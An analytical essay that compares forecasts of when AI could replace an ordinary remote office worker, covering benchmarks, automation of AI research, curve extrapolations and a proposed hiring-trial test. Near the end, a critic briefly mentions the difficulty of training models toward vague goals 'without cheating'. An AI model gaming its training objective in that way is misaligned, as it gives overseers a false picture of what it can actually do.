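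Training adds to the advantage, because a developer can give a model millions of mathematics problems and reward every correct answer automatically, but has no similar way to reward a good explanation of freight costs. This probably isn't the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes how powerful new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged as its models got better at predicting text, and says nobody could be sure beforehand that they would appear at that point. If so, developers can't easily predict the order in which abilities will arrive, and a scale like the five levels is more of a guess than a plan.

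### Are proofs a special case?

One could accept all this and still defend the usual order by arguing that mathematics is an exception because it is unusually tidy, like chess, while most research resembles office work. A biologist has to work with unreliable equipment, half-documented data and colleagues who remember why an earlier experiment went wrong. If AI has trouble with that kind of mess in an accounts department, it will have at least as much trouble in a laboratory, where nobody knows what the answer should look like.

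A good deal of evidence supports this. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems but 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, OpenAI's test of scientific reasoning in genetics. The agents that spent six days on unpublished AI research questions wrote papers that reviewers rejected. *TasteVal* found that hiding the score roughly halved Opus 5's multiplier.

*TasteVal* is also evidence against it. Unlike proving a theorem, training a language model gives noisy results and no final proof, and the Researcher has to learn from one experiment before planning the next. Opus 5.5 still did better than the experts. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with clear goals and quick, dependable scoring, the same features that make mathematics suitable for AI.

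Scores for messier science are rising too. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored below 5% on the original version of the test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7% on the new one. It also suggests that models might solve nearly all of the benchmark by the end of 2026. Astra's 37.1% in September makes that forecast look optimistic, but it is still an improvement on Sol's score.

The sceptics are probably right that proofs are weak evidence about most research. They are less convincing if they conclude that routine work must come first, because routine work can be just as hard to specify and check. A clear goal and an easy, reliable check seem to matter more than whether anyone has done the task before.

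| | Clear goal and cheap check | Unclear goal or expensive check |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | Matching bank lines to the ledger; rerunning a published experiment | Finding out why freight costs rose; dealing with half an answer from the warehouse |
| Novel research | Proving a stated conjecture; improving a model's score on a fixed test | Choosing what to study; deciding whether a surprising result matters |

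AI has made quick progress on the tasks in the left-hand column of both rows, such as rerunning published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less solved the benchmark fifteen months later. An accounts clerk does both tasks in the top right every month, and progress in proving theorems is unlikely to make either much easier for AI.

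The table's division is too neat, because many jobs mix the two kinds of work so closely that a company can't hand over one to AI without the other.

### Does automated research need a drop-in worker first?

A company could automate much of its AI research without having a system that could work in other offices. Aschenbrenner argued that AI can speed up its own development by automating only AI research. Researchers at AI companies work almost entirely on computers, and they know their own jobs very well, so they know what to train a model to do.

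An AI company can also afford to adapt the job to AI agents by writing special tools, recording how its staff work and employing people to supervise the agents. For a developer spending billions on computing, this costs little compared with what faster research might be worth.

Some of a researcher's office work may disappear. For example, Epoch AI suggests that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising the main findings if they can share information in another way. It also warns that AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, which its list of sixty tasks would miss.

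AI already does much of the routine work around experiments. OpenAI gave Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, generous early access to GPT-6 Astra. Latent Space used it to watch training runs, look through data, find problems, fix them and start again. It compared this to the work of a junior engineer, who might charge between $200 and $1,000 a day, and said that Astra could do it for $100 over two days. The comparison leaves out the time people spent directing and checking the model. Still, this routine work needs a lot of technical knowledge, and Astra seems to do it well in a setting built for programmers.

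People can keep doing the part of research that AI does badly. In a passage quoted by skybrian, Anthropic argued that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research taste. People would spend most of their time setting the direction, which is less than a tenth of the work, and Claude would do the rest. If people did 5% of the work and the other 95% took no time, research could be up to 20 times as fast.

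That is an upper limit, and METR estimates the actual speed-up at about twofold. People also have to read what the agents produce, and large experiments take time no matter how quickly someone plans them. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says there are no clear bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

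Removing people completely would be harder. An AI that ran a research programme would have to remember unfinished work for months, learn from corrections, notice its own mistakes and know when to ask for help. These abilities are also most of what an accounts department would want. But the AI company would need them in only one place, where its own engineers could fix problems.

Research automation could therefore come first and help to produce the drop-in worker. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to remove the remaining obstacles to automating other jobs. They might do so by finding a better way for models to learn on the job, which is an AI research problem. They would find it harder to discover how a particular haulier sends its bills, because an AI would still have to learn that from the company's accounts staff.

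## Forecasts of when it will arrive

Hardly anyone has forecast the drop-in knowledge worker exactly as defined here. Published dates are generally for related milestones, some of them much harder to reach, so two forecasters whose dates are ten years apart may disagree less than they seem to.

### How the older forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner arrived at his date of 2027 by counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that more computing power and better algorithms had together put GPT-4 between 4.5 and 6 orders of magnitude ahead of GPT-2. He expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with 5 as his best guess. In his view, the first jump had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student, and a second, plus the three missing ingredients, would produce the drop-in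 worker. He gave no probability and warned that the error bars were large.

Most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) notes that four months after Aschenbrenner described a model that thinks at length before answering, OpenAI released one. Models also nearly solved a graduate-level science test within the one or two generations he had expected. His political forecasts did much worse. The US government, for example, has not taken over the leading AI companies.

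The drop-in worker is not forecast to arrive until the end of 2027. Of the three ingredients, long thinking has arrived, computer use is most of the way there, and onboarding has progressed the least. Counting orders of magnitude could not have shown which would lag. Aschenbrenner has since started an investment firm, which Dubach describes as a hedge against Aschenbrenner's own forecast.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In July 2027 it releases Agent-3-mini, a "cheap remote worker" that costs a tenth as much as the company's best internal model and is better than the typical OpenBrain employee, according to Spoke's summary in a blog post. A co-author later explained that in remote jobs outside AI research, Agent-3-mini would more likely match the median employee or do somewhat worse, which is very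 close to a drop-in knowledge worker.

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest over the next few decades, 2027 can be the most likely year even though the event will probably happen later.

The authors scored the scenario against events and put progress at about 65% of what they had predicted. The newsletter Second Thoughts carries an objection that this number came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors estimated uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work, at only 17% of the predicted level. AI companies' revenue started below the prediction and later overtook it. In November 2026 the group concluded that AI was already speeding up AI development by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

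In June 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel gave separate forecasts for two abilities that other forecasters combine. His even-odds date was 2028 for an AI that could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites, emailing people for missing invoices and filing the form. His date was 2032 for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. An author of *AI 2027* replied that he roughly agreed about the taxes but expected on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, because automated research would speed everything up.

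Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told Patel that an AI would handle such taxes reliably by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, their forecast looks too early. Even the best model fails most of Surge AI's tax assignments, although those are professional work and probably harder than Patel's taxes.

Patel has since moved to earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said this would take most of a decade. Since some experts are people who have learned how one employer works, the new forecast implies that he also expects AI to learn on the job before 2032.

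Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, argued in April 2025 that automating remote work would take decades. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that his median forecast for full automation is 2040, and that he gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. The 2040 forecast isn't directly comparable with the 2025 one because full automation covers more than remote work.

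### Forecasts from late 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now forecasts two main milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists roughly when an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect SAR in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

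A TED-AI could do everything a drop-in knowledge worker does, though it might exceed the cost limit. Anyone who gives a TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 should therefore give the drop-in worker at least about a 50% chance too. This reasoning doesn't apply to an SAR, which might be very bad at accounting.

These forecasts have moved a lot in one year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Little changed in August. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) moved from about 2030 to 2027 in November. Mowshowitz puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

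November's jump was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

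Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes two levels of AGI. Minimal AGI is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI can do everything human minds have done, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after Minimal AGI. On 25 November 2026 he raised the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 to more than 50%, provisionally 65%, Digg reported.

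Minimal AGI may not amount to a drop-in worker, because its standard is a typical person, and a typical person can't close a company's accounts without training. An agent could be trained to do that job if it learned as fast as a typical person, but not if it only matched what people can do untrained.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, around 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that by AGI Hassabis means human-level ability across a broad range of thinking. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI that knows only the physics of 1911 has to work out general relativity. Routine office work doesn't require that ability, so the drop-in worker could arrive well before AGI as he defines it.

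Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. This is the closest definition to the drop-in knowledge worker. The post treats the spread of such AI through the economy as a separate question, and predicts that superhuman AI will arrive before employers have finished adopting human-level AI.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date and probability | Main method |
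|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | An agent that can do jobs people do remotely | 2027, no probability | Growth in effective compute |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A cheap remote worker | July 2027 in the scenario; medians later | Trends and judgement |
| Patel, 2025 | AI that does a small business's taxes | 50% by 2028 | Judgement |
| Patel, 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job like a person | 50% by 2032 | Judgement |
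| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 | Judgement |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Human-level ability across a broad range of thinking | Within two to three years, no probability | Judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Several models and judgement |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI that does what most people's minds can do | About 65% before 2028 | Judgement |
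| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | Judgement |

### Surveys and forecasting questions

Surveys of experts give later dates than most forecasts in the table, partly because the surveys are older. Researchers surveyed at AI conferences in 2018 gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of human tasks by 2043. Schaal (2025) reports this result in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* and adds that a consensus among computer scientists is limited evidence about the labour market.

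A much larger survey shows how much the wording matters. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the forecast reached 50% in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task, yet the researchers put it 69 years later. Neither question separated office work from physical work.

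Forecasting platforms are stricter about wording, because someone eventually has to decide whether the event has happened. In a long-running Metaculus question, forecasters predict when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour conversation test against determined questioners, do very well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. These conditions are fairly easy to check, but they are a poor substitute for office work. An AI could do office work well and still fail because it can't assemble the car, while a system that passed might be untested on routine office tasks such as dealing with a late invoice.

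### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest way to forecast arrival is to extrapolate a measure of progress until it reaches a chosen threshold. METR's time horizon is a popular measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* but admit that their use of it has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, which can move the forecast date by years.

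They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An AI that makes no difference has an uplift of 1, so they subtract 1 and estimate how fast the remainder doubles. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. One doubling makes them twice as fast, and another makes them three times as fast. This measure is closer to actual work than a test score, but it depends on people's estimates of their own productivity.

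Compute-based models estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires and when developers will have it. The AI Futures Project's model adds a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up further AI research. For the November update, Lifland and colleagues converted METR's assessment into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, then kept only the runs of their model that matched that figure. Half of those runs reached an SAR by February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

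Several methods point to roughly the same time, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of them use the same few measurements from one or two companies. The most optimistic version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. That is a good reason to doubt both the model and the measured speed-up, which METR itself thought might be as low as 1.3.

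Forecasters then adjust the result by judgement, or use judgement alone, as Legg and Hassabis seem to. Judgement lets forecasters consider things no curve includes, such as whether models are learning to ask sensible questions. But it is hard to check, and Legg and Hassabis both help run a company that is trying to build what they are forecasting.

### An extrapolation from two points

The Remote Labor Index makes it easy to see how much depends on the choice of curve. The best automation rate on its freelance projects rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, or about eight months later. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the second figure as 16.1%, which would hardly change the dates.)

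Exponential growth multiplies the rate by the same number every month. The rate rose 6.3-fold in eight months, so it doubled about every three months. At that pace, the 3.2-fold increase from 15.8% to 50% would take another five months, until early December 2026. The rate would pass 100% by March 2027, which is impossible, so growth has to slow at some point.

A logistic curve assumes that the odds of success are multiplied by the same number every month. They rose from 1 to 39 to about 1 to 5.3, a 7.3-fold increase. Reaching a 50% success rate, where the odds are 1 to 1, requires another 5.3-fold increase, which takes 6.7 months at the same pace. This moves the forecast date for 50% to late January 2027.

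| Curve through the same two points | Reaches 50% | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Early December 2026 | February 2027 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 100% | Late January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 60% | May 2027 | Never |
| Logistic, levelling off at 40% | Never | Never |
| Straight line | March 2028 | June 2030 |

The first two curves differ by less than two months at 50% but by almost a year at 95%, and employers care more about the 95% level. The ceiling matters even more, because some projects might need an ability that AI won't have for years, such as judging by eye whether an animation moves naturally, and the curve would then level off early.

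All five curves pass exactly through both points, so their fit can't show which one is right. Exponential and logistic curves also look almost the same at low scores and separate only later. At the start of December 2026, the exponential curve gives 50% and the ordinary logistic curve gives 39%. A new score on 240 projects has a margin of error of about six points, so it could begin to tell these two apart, but the leaderboard has no results for the latest models.

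The data points are also doubtful, because the later models had better tools, more time and a critic agent. If the 2025 models would have scored 5% under the same conditions, the logistic curve would reach 50% in mid-May 2027 instead of late January. That shift is about twice as large as the one from choosing between the exponential and logistic curves. Even a 50% score would be little evidence of how well AI could do clerical work, because the test consists largely of design and media work.

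### Automated researchers and automated clerks

Most of the forecasts that moved forward in November are about AI research. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, for example, Christiano (2026) expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI starts to automate its own development. Such forecasts extend to office work only if the automated researchers quickly build an AI that is good at everything else.

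Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that current models can solve famous mathematical problems but "can't be my video editor", and that it is wrong to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. He expects AI research to be automated first because it has good measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Automated researchers could then make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting models would be more capable overall.

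One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replies that most of the difficulty is in turning a vague goal into something a model can be trained towards without cheating. Patel answers that improvements in learning methods usually carry over from one field to another. Researchers invented the transformer design for translation, for example, and language models now use it for almost everything. His argument is good for general ability but weaker for office work that depends on a firm's unwritten habits.

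Automated research and the drop-in worker it might lead to also have separate odds. If someone gives automated research a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance of then leading to a drop-in worker within the following year, their forecast implies a 30% chance of a drop-in worker by that route by the end of 2028. Ordinary progress could raise the overall chance.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the feedback loop. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will make such rapid progress over the next three years with a fixed supply of computing power and data, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Much of the gap between the 2027 and 2040 forecasts therefore comes from a dispute about AI laboratories, which better tests of office work would do little to settle.

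### A rule for deciding when it has arrived

To settle a bet, forecasters need to agree on what would count. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who wanted to bet on AI doing half of all knowledge jobs first asked for a definition of "knowledge work" and for new kinds of jobs to be included.

Employment figures would be a bad test of whether the drop-in worker has arrived, because jobs disappear for many reasons and, as Arvind Narayanan argues in Normal Tech's *What will be left for us to work on?*, no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Benchmarks would be little better, because developers can train for them.

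A large trial in ordinary offices would avoid most of this. The rule could be as follows:

1. An independent body picks 200 vacant posts at random from common office occupations, in organisations that don't develop AI. A person must be able to do each post entirely from home, and most of the work must be recurring.
2. It randomly gives 100 posts to newly hired people and 100 to copies of one AI system, whose version stays fixed.
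3. The AI gets the accounts, documents and training that a new employee would. Nobody may redesign the job or write special software for it. If a bank or a law refuses access to an AI, a person carries out that step exactly as the AI instructs.
4. After six months, managers from similar organisations examine the work, the errors and the total cost, including the hours colleagues spent helping and checking. Without knowing who held the post, they decide whether they would keep the worker.
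5. The milestone has arrived if they would keep the AI in at least 60 of its 100 posts. The official date is the day the trial began.

The threshold is 60 because an AI able to hold only half of such posts would reach 60 by luck less than 3% of the time. The 100 people show how strict the managers are. If the managers would keep only 55 of them, the standard is too high and the trial needs new judges.

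Optimists should be able to accept this rule because it requires no original research, physical work or widespread adoption, and it lets the AI make the mistakes a satisfactory employee makes. Sceptics get jobs that the developer didn't choose, a full count of the help the AI needed, and enough time to see whether it still makes its first-month mistakes in the sixth. At $25 an hour, the wages of the 100 people would come to about $2.5 million.

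The two sides might still disagree about very rare disasters. If an AI made one ruinous payment in every thousand months of work, six months of work in 100 jobs would more likely than not include no such payment. If an insurer were willing to cover the AI's mistakes for about what it charges to cover a human clerk's, that would be useful further evidence.
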